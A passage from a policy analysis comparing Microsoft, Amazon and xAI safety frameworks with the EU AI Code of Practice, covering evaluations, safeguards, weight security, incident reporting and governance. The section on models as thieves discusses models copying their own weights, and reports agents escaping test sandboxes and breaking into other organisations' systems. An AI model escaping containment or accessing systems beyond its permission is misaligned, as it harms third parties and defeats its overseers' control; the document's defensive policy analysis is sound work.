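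More generally, small gains can add up across models. If a developer disregarded an increase of two percentage points in each new model and then used that model as the next reference, the score would be ten points higher after five models. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this, because a model that completes the full process can itself become a reference. A careful developer would keep comparing new models with the original reference model.

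### How long does outside testing take?

The calendar below uses two periods that the Code gives as examples rather than fixed minimums, 20 business days for a public call and 20 for testing. The other steps are assumptions.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The developer holds a public call for evaluators |
| 5–6 | It selects evaluators, signs contracts and arranges secure access |
| 7–10 | The evaluators test the model |
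| 11 | The developer studies the results and decides whether to proceed |
| 12 | Launch |

The developer can look for evaluators while it is still training the model, so only the last few weeks need to delay a launch. A company with standing agreements could skip the call. Evaluators could also start on an early version, as they did with Grok 4.20, but the developer would then have to check that later training hadn't changed the results. If the evaluators find a serious problem, the developer needs time to fix the model and test it again.

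Even four weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. xAI placed Grok 4.5 on the EU market on 14 July 2026, according to its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* gives 12 August for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the same model. If external evaluators had started testing a finished Grok 4.6 on the day Grok 4.5 was released, their 20 business days would have left xAI one day to read the results. The exemption might cover an update like this, but only if the new version was no more capable in the relevant ways, and companies usually release updates because they improve on the previous version.

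### Are there enough evaluators, and can they keep a secret?

Few organisations understand both virology and AI testing, and fewer still are secure enough to handle a model without safeguards. To use invented numbers, ten developers that each release two models a year, with four risks per model, would need 80 evaluations. At 20 business days each, that is 1,600 days of work, or about seven teams working all year. This seems achievable overall, but launches tend to cluster, and a cybersecurity team can't do the virology evaluations.

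The Code deals with a shortage of external evaluators mainly by exempting developers whose search for one fails. Smaller companies can also ask the AI Office for help, and the exemption for similarly safe models further reduces demand for evaluators. A developer could abuse the failed-search exception by offering unattractive terms, receiving no suitable applications and claiming that it had tried. It would have to justify using the exception in its Model Report, so preventing this abuse depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines the search.

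Developers may also object that every outsider with access to an unguarded model is another person who could leak or misuse it. The concern is fair, and developers can't avoid it by leaving the filters on, as METR's request for tests with the safeguards off shows. The Code's safety and security chapter allows a signatory to admit fewer evaluators to the unguarded version, select them more strictly and impose tighter security. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or online without holding a copy of the weights. Before release, the signatory can also run background checks on anyone who might get access to the weights.

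## Safeguards and security of model weights

When a developer accepts a model with a dangerous capability, it usually does so because of the model's safeguards. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safeguards such as refusals and filters, and Commitment 6 covers security, above all the protection of the weights. The safeguards depend on that security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Amazon and Microsoft already sold secure computing to governments and banks, so they had more in place for security than for most of the Code's other requirements. xAI claimed a fairly high level of security but gave almost no detail.

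### Safeguards against misuse

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way they release the model. It lists eight types of safeguard as examples and leaves the choice to the signatory. Some are common, such as cleaning the training data or releasing a model in stages. Others are closer to research projects, such as quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, or defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards.

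How a developer releases a model determines which safeguards still work. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can filter every request and close abusive accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters. Fine-tuning services fall in between, because a customer could weaken a model's refusals by training it on examples of harmful answers, but the developer could still filter the model's outputs.

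| Safeguard | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | No mention | Looks for and removes data that could cause unsafe behaviour | No mention |
| Refusal | "State-of-the-art" refusal techniques | Training on examples and human feedback | Safety training, plus standing instructions to the model |
| Filters and monitoring | Monitors for abuse and, as appropriate, checks the model's written reasoning | Blocks or rewrites harmful prompts and answers | Filters for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism |
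| Staged or limited release | Trusted users first, as appropriate | No mention | Different features for different types of user |
| Resistance to harmful fine-tuning | No mention | Trains models to withstand it | No mention |
| Verdict on Measure 5.1 | Partly met | Met on paper for misuse | Partly met |

Amazon has the strongest case for meeting the Code's requirement that safeguards withstand attacks, because it addresses both of the Code's example attacks, jailbreaks and fine-tuning. It doesn't explain how its training makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, or how resistant the model becomes. xAI also works on resistance to jailbreaks, but in 2025 it relied on its basic refusal policy against cyberattacks, and it reserves the right to change any of its listed safeguards.

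The weak spots in xAI's biology filter and Nova Premier's answers to dangerous questions showed that these promises are hard to keep.

The three companies offer much less protection against a model that misbehaves on its own. xAI trains its models to prioritize instructions in a set order, which should make them easier to control. Microsoft's 2025 framework mentions automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which might reveal a plan to deceive its overseers, but the 2026 revision omits it.

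### The attacker in the Code

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write down a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include two specific types of attacker, and the signatory can add others.

The first is an outside group that does not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define it as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Over six months, a team of ten would be well funded, with up to about EUR 16,700 per person per month.

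The second category is insiders. It includes disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. It also covers accidental leaks.

A signatory must add any "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code leaves each signatory to judge when these include foreign intelligence services, though a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no state wants it.

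Measure 6.2 requires the controls in Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The appendix has 25 objectives, and its controls include email filters against phishing and checks for tampered training data. A signatory may introduce the controls in stages as a model becomes more capable, and must maintain them until it publishes or securely deletes the weights.

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if anyone can download a more capable one. The reasoning is that few people would steal a model when a better one is free. The exemption probably covers many small, cheap models, and more of them as open models improve.

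The exemption has two weaknesses. The Code doesn't explain how to compare a model with an open rival that is better at most things but worse at virology. A cautious signatory would protect that model, since its skill at virology is the reason someone might steal it. The exemption also removes the duty to guard against sabotage, and an attacker might want to tamper with a widely used model even if it isn't worth stealing.

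### Secure against whom?

Microsoft is the only one of the three to mention both outside attackers and insiders in its security goal. Once a model scores "high" for any tracked capability, Microsoft promises security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It is unclear whether "most" includes the attackers described in the Code, because a group of ten professionals that can spend EUR 1 million on one target is presumably among the stronger ones. Microsoft and the Code refer to the same RAND report on securing model weights, so their goals may be based on similar attackers.

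The bigger problem is with models that score low or medium. Those that qualify for Microsoft's screening get "robust baseline security protection", but Microsoft doesn't name the attackers this baseline should stop. The Code's minimum goal applies to every model with systemic risk that isn't exempt.

Microsoft assigns the score after its deeper tests, when the weights already exist, so a thief could take them while they have only baseline protection. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to plan for a model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones. Microsoft partly meets Measure 6.1.

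Amazon describes its security measures in detail but doesn't say which attackers they must withstand or how capable those attackers are, so it does not meet Measure 6.1. It writes of protecting assets from "both external and internal threats" and of tracking dozens of advanced hacking groups, but it doesn't say which of these groups it expects to keep out.

xAI states that its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. This is a stronger claim than Microsoft's, because it applies to xAI's models in general and doesn't contain the word "most". But "motivated" describes how much the attacker wants the weights, and reveals nothing about the attacker's skill, budget or time. A student and a professional gang could both qualify.

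xAI doesn't mention insiders. An employee is literally a non-state actor, so one could stretch the phrase to include staff, but the passage contains no measure aimed at them. xAI partly meets Measure 6.1 because it names one of the two required types of attacker.

xAI does address a danger that Appendix 4 doesn't list. It tries to stop people from collecting its models' reasoning on a large scale and using it to train a model of their own, a technique called distillation. Someone who can cheaply reproduce a model's abilities in this way has less need to steal it, so this is a sensible addition.

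### Six controls compared

The next table compares the 2025 frameworks with six of the controls in Appendix 4.

| Control | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every device and location that stores the weights | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Strong encryption in storage and transit | Partly met | Met on paper | Not met |
| Confidential computing while the model runs | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
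| Access only for people and software that need it | Partly met | Met on paper | Not met |
| Background checks on employees and contractors | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Sandboxes to stop a model copying itself out | Not met | Partly met | Not met |

A company can't protect a copy of a model's weights it has forgotten about. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and researchers make temporary copies for experiments. Amazon encrypts those temporary copies, but none of the three companies promises to keep a register of where all the copies are.

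The EU Code's safety and security chapter requires stored model weights to be encrypted with at least 256-bit security and the keys to be kept in a dedicated security chip. Amazon uses AES-256, which meets this level, and a key management service with certified hardware, which should count as equivalent to the chip. Microsoft requires encrypted weights for high-risk models but doesn't specify a key length or how it stores the keys.

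Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them to run it. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data hidden even from the people who operate the machine. Amazon runs its models on its Nitro system, which it designed to prevent any operator from getting in. The Code also requires attestation, which is technical proof that the hardware is running the right software, but Amazon's framework doesn't mention it.

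Amazon's engineers must belong to the correct permission group and use a hardware security token to access any model data. Amazon regularly audits these groups and updates them automatically when people change jobs. Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core researchers and the safety and security teams, but doesn't commit to multi-factor authentication or to reviewing access every six months.

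Amazon runs background checks on all employees as far as local law allows, and monitors their use of sensitive files for unusual patterns. It doesn't say whether it also checks contractors. Microsoft promises protection against insider threats but doesn't mention vetting insiders.

The table may rate Microsoft slightly too low, because the company refers to published standards instead of describing every control. These standards include SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from NIST. A lenient reader could credit Microsoft with much of what the standards contain, but the company applies them only "as relevant and appropriate".

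xAI may well encrypt its weights and vet its staff without saying so, and companies have a good reason to keep some security details private, since attackers can read frameworks too. But Amazon filled three pages without obviously helping anyone break in, and naming the attacker one plans for gives away very little.

Amazon's results are strong because many controls in Appendix 4 are ordinary good practice for any company with valuable data, and Amazon's own appendix mostly describes security it already had for its employees and cloud customers. Microsoft also runs the infrastructure on which it trains its models. The AI-specific controls were newer to all the developers.

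### When the model is the thief

A model might copy its weights to a computer outside its developer's control, where nobody could shut it down. Samwald and colleagues treat this as an insider threat and require sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach.

Amazon runs its computing clusters in isolated networks with firewalls and detailed logs. This would make it harder for a model to escape, so Amazon gets a "partly met", but it doesn't discuss models as possible attackers or promise to isolate the code they write and run. xAI mentions models that secretly replicate across servers, but only as a reason to track their hacking skills. Microsoft says critical-risk models "will likely" need physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights.

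Such a limit could be quite effective, because it would give the security team far more time to notice a theft. Transferring one terabyte of model weights would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. But Microsoft doesn't commit to the limit, which wouldn't apply to models below the critical level.

Events in 2026 showed that sandboxes can fail. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an OpenAI agent in a cybersecurity test that July used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a configuration error had left its models connected to the internet and they had accessed other organisations' systems.

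These models were not trying to steal their own weights. To do that, a model would also need access to the company's weight storage, so strict access controls help against models as well as people. Still, a developer that assumes its sandbox works takes a considerable risk.

### Who checks the security?

Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to obtain assurance that their controls meet the Security Goal, which is difficult without a defined goal. If three testers fail to break in during one week, that is little evidence that the controls would stop ten professionals working for several months.

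Amazon uses penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties, and its central security teams review every AI project. Outside firms have also reviewed the design of Nitro, which is only one of the systems protecting the weights. Microsoft promises "advanced security red teaming" for high-risk models, in which testers imitate attackers who might want the weights, and will involve third parties "where appropriate". xAI does not commit to any security testing, internal or external. None of the three mentions periodic tests of staff integrity, which the appendix also requires.

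The Code requires outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". Amazon and Microsoft could reasonably argue that theirs is adequate. But each company makes that judgement itself, and a team that designed a system may miss its weaknesses.

Microsoft's 2026 revision left most of the security section unchanged. Microsoft now uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but doesn't say which level it aims for. It also now screens every model covered by the EU's frontier rules, so its baseline security applies to more models.

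### The Commission's first requests

The first use of the AI Act's enforcement powers concerned security. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers the requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

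One set of requests dealt with copyright and training data, and the other covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the focus of the second set as protecting models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". Amazon's appendix would answer many questions about physical and human risks, but very few about AI-related ones.

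TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later told journalists the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations.

It is not publicly known whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI received a request. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission left out some developers with which it had already been in close dialogue, so not receiving a request would not show that the Commission was worried or satisfied.

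Inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. It also reported that some experts doubt the Act covers accidents during testing, before a model reaches the market, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. Signatories have less room to argue that testing is exempt, because Commitment 6 covers a model's entire life, including development.

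## Incident tracking and reporting

If a model's safeguards fail after release and serious harm results, Commitment 9 of the Code requires the signatory to find out what happened, tell the AI Office within days and keep reporting until it has dealt with the problem. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all had some way of detecting and handling problems with their models, but none promised to report them to a regulator by a deadline.

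### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
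- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this quite broad. A model that wrote the malware for an attack would count even if a person launched it.

The definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but the Code applies to the models inside them. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask whether the "involvement of their model" led to the harm. A developer may therefore have to report an incident involving a product that another company built.

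The definition also doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code puts in a separate category that includes the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. But if the thief copies the weights and never uses them, it is hard to identify any of the harms in the Act. Because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, a signatory could argue that it needn't report such a theft. This argument seems weak, since the Code explicitly names the theft of weights, but the wording allows it.

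Accidents during testing are another unclear case, as the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in showed. The Act's recitals, which help interpret the law but aren't binding, suggest that such accidents can count. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code's reporting duty also covers a model's entire life.

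### Finding out that something went wrong

Developers need to notice incidents before they can report them. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, partly to check whether the risks are still acceptable. It also gives outside evaluators access to released models. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example monitoring methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and searches of known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using a model. Signatories that build their models into their own products must monitor them there too, so xAI must monitor how people use Grok in its products.

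Measure 9.1 adds sources outside the company, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on the model about any direct channels for reporting incidents. These outside sources matter most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

In its 2025 framework, xAI pointed out that it is difficult to rely on outsiders to report incidents. Users of a social network can see and report one another's abusive posts, but most conversations with an AI model are private. The only person who sees a dangerous answer may be the one who wanted it, and the victims of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used a model. This is a good reason not to rely on user reports alone, and it makes the developer's own monitoring more important.

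### Why keep records before anything happens?

The Code requires signatories to have processes for recording relevant information before a serious incident occurs. Samwald and colleagues explain that the evidence is often scattered across an organisation and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident.

Suppose a company deletes conversation logs after 30 days, and police tell it that an attacker used its model 60 days ago. The company may still be able to identify the model, but it can no longer see what the attacker typed, what the model answered or which filter failed. Without that information, it can't properly explain the incident or be confident of preventing another.

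Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, are useful for the same reason. A signatory doesn't have to report each one separately, but when it reports a later incident, it must include any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to that incident. It can only do this if it recorded the near misses at the time.

Keeping more logs increases the risk to privacy, because chatbot conversations can include medical problems, business secrets and other things people wouldn't want a company to store. The Code's examples include "privacy-preserving logging", and Microsoft writes that it weighs its safety and security goals against legal and privacy considerations. The Code doesn't set a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs, so companies have to decide for themselves how to balance safety and privacy.

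### What the report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first report must cover seven of them, as far as the company knows:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
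7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The remaining two, which can follow later, are a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses. The analysis includes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

A company that lacks some of this information notes that in the report, so it can't delay reporting because its investigation is unfinished. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that whether the principle will hold in practice "remains to be seen". Companies that doubt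 the principle will hold have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

### Deadlines

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The last column shows that deadline for a company that learns on 1 March that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 March |
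| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 6 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 11 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 16 March |

A company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company without good monitoring could meet every deadline and still report an attack to the AI Office months after it happened.

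The two-day category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If a cyberattack cut off a city's electricity and engineers restored it the next day, the disruption would be serious but arguably not irreversible, so the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would probably apply instead.

The next table follows one breach from start to finish, assuming that the company learns of its model's involvement on 1 March 2027, files each report on the last permitted day and resolves the incident on 15 May.

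| Date | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2027 | First report, with the seven items |
| 3 April | First update, four weeks later |
| 1 May | Second update |
| 14 July | Final report with all nine items, 60 days after the incident was resolved |
| 14 July 2032 | End of the minimum five years for keeping the final report |

The first deadline falls on a Saturday. The Code uses "business days" elsewhere but only "days" here, so filing on the Friday would be safer.

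An incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Blocking the attacker's account on the first day would not be enough if others could still misuse the model in the same way, so the company would have to keep providing updates at least every four weeks. The five-year period runs from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later.

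If several similar incidents happen within these periods, the company may cover them in one set of reports, but the deadlines for the first incident still apply.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent. act legal suggests that the form should have had a clear field for marking a report as the first, an update or the final one. The flaw is small, but with updates every four weeks, the AI Office could receive many versions of the same report.

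The Commission has also drafted longer guidance on serious incidents, but for a different duty. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) concerns Article 73 of the Act, which will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) says the guidance does not cover the Article 55 duty on models with systemic risk.

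Both duties could apply to one event. If a company sold a high-risk medical system built on Amazon's model and the system contributed to a patient's death, the company would report to a national authority under Article 73. If the model carried systemic risk, Amazon would also have to report to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since answered some questions about incident reporting for general-purpose models in an FAQ. CADE also reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, that it expected these to intensify after August 2026, and that it would use its formal powers when discussions weren't enough. The AI Office would therefore probably discuss a late or incomplete report with the company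 before fining it.

### What the 2025 frameworks promised

| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Finding incidents through outside sources and reports (Measure 9.1) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Addressing serious incidents (Measure 1.2) | Met on paper | Met on paper | Partly met |
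| Recording and reporting the nine items (Measure 9.2) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Reporting by fixed deadlines (Measure 9.3) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Keeping incident records for five years (Measure 9.4) | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Microsoft monitors for abuse and provides channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns, including "serious incidents that may pose public safety and national security risks". This covers much of Measure 9.1, though Microsoft doesn't commit to searching news reports or incident databases. It then applies safeguards and fixes "as appropriate" and updates its guidance to customers. However, the framework doesn't commit Microsoft to passing reports on to any authority.

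Amazon has "incident escalation and response pathways" for quickly fixing reported AI safety incidents, including jailbreaks. Its cloud business has security teams working around the clock and staff who detect abuse through monitoring and outside reports. Amazon also shares information about threats with government agencies and other AI developers. This helps others defend themselves, but it is different from telling a regulator that a company's own model helped a hacking group.

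Amazon's record-keeping was close to some of these requirements. It keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years, twice as long as the Code requires for incident records, but it doesn't specify how long it keeps records of AI incidents.

xAI describes its possible responses in the most detail. If it learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it "may" notify law enforcement, revoke the accounts involved, shut the system down temporarily and hold a post-mortem (a review of what went wrong). These are sensible steps, and Microsoft and Amazon don't mention an emergency shutdown at all. But because of the word "may", xAI doesn't commit itself to any of them. The list is also mostly about preventing or stopping a disaster, whereas Commitment 9 also covers harm that has already happened. The police are not the AI Office, either.

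xAI gets a "partly met" for addressing incidents because of a different passage. It writes that it monitors public interactions with Grok on X and responds rapidly to the risks it sees there. That is a plain statement of what the company does, although it covers only public use and the kinds of risk in the framework.

All three companies needed a new process to meet the deadlines missing from their frameworks, but this was probably not very difficult for Microsoft and Amazon, because large cloud providers already have to report data breaches to European regulators. Tracing an incident back to a model is probably harder, since an attacker may have used several models along with ordinary hacking tools.

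### What the revisions added

In February 2026, Microsoft extended its framework's passage on incidents to cover investigating serious incidents, reporting to "regulatory authorities and impacted customers as appropriate", and reviewing its policies and practices afterwards. This fills the largest gap in the 2025 text, but Microsoft doesn't say what it will report or how soon.

Amazon was still using its 2025 framework in January 2026. xAI's June 2026 framework has a new section on incident reporting. xAI lists ways it may detect incidents, including internal testing, automatic alerts, public comments on X, and reports from employees, users and companies that build on its models. It also commits to investigating the causes and effects of critical incidents, but still says only that it "may" revoke accounts, shut systems down and hold post-mortems.

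xAI now promises to give the authorities its incident report "within the required deadlines" when the incident is "reportable under applicable laws and regulations". This is firmer than Microsoft's "as appropriate". There is a catch, though. The Act itself requires only reporting "without undue delay", and the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days are in the Code, which is voluntary. Read literally, xAI's framework doesn't commit it to those deadlines, although its signature on the Code does.

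### Grok's sexualised images

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok users made sexualised images of real people without their consent, and many of the images appeared publicly on X. The case tests how Commitment 9 applies to harms less dramatic than building a weapon or attacking a power grid.

The most likely category is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which requires a first report within 15 days. A realistic sexual image of an identifiable person can violate their rights to privacy and data protection under EU law. Some victims may also have suffered serious harm to their mental health, which has the same reporting deadline.

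xAI could argue that it owed no report because it could have left such images off its list of systemic risks, since weaker models can make them too. But Commitment 9 doesn't limit reporting to the risks on that list, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. xAI's best reply would be that signatories should interpret the whole Code in light of its purpose, which is to manage systemic risk. The case for reporting seems stronger, but the text doesn't settle the question.

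It is also unclear which model was responsible. A chatbot can pass a request to a separate image generator, which may not be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. If the main model only forwarded the request, xAI could say that the model played a minor part. But the Code covers indirect involvement, which arguably includes turning a user's request into instructions for an image generator.

xAI would have found it harder to claim that it didn't know, because the images were on a public platform where the company said it was already monitoring Grok. If the duty applied, xAI could have covered many similar images in one report, with updates until it had fixed the safeguards and done what it could for the victims.

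The Code doesn't require companies or the AI Office to publish incident reports, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that xAI failed to send one to the AI Office.

In January 2026 the Commission publicly opened formal proceedings against X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. Under that law, the Commission could examine how X had built Grok into its platform and could already impose fines. Its power to fine model providers under the AI Act didn't begin until August 2026.

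xAI's 2025 framework would have been little help to the people in the images. It doesn't mention sexual images, and it doesn't oblige xAI to shut down a feature that produces them. The June 2026 framework doesn't mention them either. Its new promise to investigate applies to "critical incidents or imminent threats", and xAI doesn't define a critical incident, so it is unclear whether a repeat would qualify.

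## Who is responsible for risk inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide in advance who manages problems such as users turning a chatbot against real people or a test producing an alarming score, and who checks that work. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon both said who decides whether to release a model, while xAI promised to have "risk owners" but didn't say which posts they would hold. None of the three clearly gave a top executive from outside research and product the job of monitoring the whole process.

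### Four jobs

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. Samwald and colleagues also describe an arrangement that they presume to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed to be sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
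| Ownership | Managing the risks from models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk process, including risk assessments, and checking how it works | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and, as appropriate, outside auditors |

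The people who create a risk are given ownership of it because they can do the most about it. A head of research, for example, can change the training data, order more tests or delay a launch. But that person also has a lot to lose from a delay, so another executive monitors the process.

Commitment 8 doesn't give the executive who monitors the risk assessment a veto over launches. The head of product could still make the final decision, as long as another top executive did the monitoring.

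A signatory can divide the work differently if responsibilities are clear at every level, from the board to the operational teams. In small and mid-sized companies, one board member can handle oversight. Their monitoring executive can also work in research and product, presumably because a start-up may not have enough executives to separate the roles.

Under Measure 1.1, the framework must describe who has which responsibility and explain whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model. None of the three companies mentions an outsider in its 2025 account of that decision.

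The next table places the posts in the 2025 frameworks alongside the Code's requirements.

| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Partly met: board oversight, but no committee named | Not met | Not met |
| Ownership | Partly met: Executive Officers or their delegates decide | Partly met: the head of the model team receives reports and senior leadership decides | Partly met: "risk owners", but no posts |
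| Support and monitoring | Partly met: the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to practices | Partly met: the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel receive some reports | Not met |
| Assurance | Met on paper: independent internal audit | Not met | Not met |
| Resources (Measure 8.2) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Risk culture (Measure 8.3) | Partly met | Partly met, for security | Partly met |

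### Microsoft's decision-makers

At Microsoft, the Executive Officers responsible for the AI governance programme receive a model's risk ratings before and after safeguards, along with a recommendation on deployment. They or their delegates make the final decision, and must also judge whether the recommendation comes from a "good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do. This check is useful because a team that wanted a low rating could get one by testing less rigorously.

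These officers seem closer to the Code's monitoring executives than to its risk owners, since their job is governance. If so, Microsoft gives the final decision to people with less at stake in a launch, which is more than the Code requires. But Microsoft doesn't limit whom they can delegate to, so an officer could in principle hand the decision to someone who runs a product. The framework also doesn't identify the executives who manage the risk while a model is in development.

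Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published that April, describes more of the company's structure. A Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Its members include corporate vice presidents who are accountable for how their divisions follow the company's AI policies. Microsoft also reports regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

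Microsoft's vice presidents could be the Code's risk owners, and its board committee could oversee them. That would fill two of the gaps in the table, but Microsoft would still have to add these roles to its framework.

Severe risks may get little attention under this structure, because it covers everything Microsoft calls responsible AI. In 2024 Microsoft staff submitted 396 cases for special review. The two that Microsoft describes in detail are a tool that drafts parts of radiology reports and a voice feature for its Copilot assistant. These deserve review, but a committee briefed on the whole programme may hear very little about a model approaching "high" on the scale for biological weapons.

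Microsoft's best candidate for the monitoring job is its Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework gives this officer only one task, reviewing changes to the company's practices before they take effect. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft 25% for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft has the highest scores of the twelve companies for naming risk owners (75%) and for internal audit (50%).

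### Is Amazon's Chief Security Officer a monitor?

Amazon sets out its procedure more clearly. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the team that tested it reports this to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards, including how the company will know that they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the safeguards' test results when deciding whether to deploy the model.

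The senior vice president is the natural owner of the risk, but runs the team that builds the models, so someone else has to do the monitoring. Of the other two recipients, the Chief Security Officer seems better suited to it, because the job includes risk assessments, which lawyers do not normally do.

The monitoring executive must belong to the company's top management and can't be responsible for research or product development. Amazon's Chief Security Officer probably meets both requirements. Amazon counts the officer among the senior leaders who receive the report, and a security chief normally protects what other people build.

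The Code requires the company to make an executive responsible for supporting and monitoring the risk process. Amazon does not give its Chief Security Officer this responsibility, and only lists the officer as a recipient of reports.

The list also applies only once a model has crossed a threshold. Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the CBRN threshold, so the framework didn't require the testing team to tell the Chief Security Officer about the model's help with planning a radiological attack. Amazon reviews all test results during its launch process but doesn't say who reviews them. An executive who hears only about crossed thresholds can't notice that models are getting steadily closer to them, or that the tests have become too easy.

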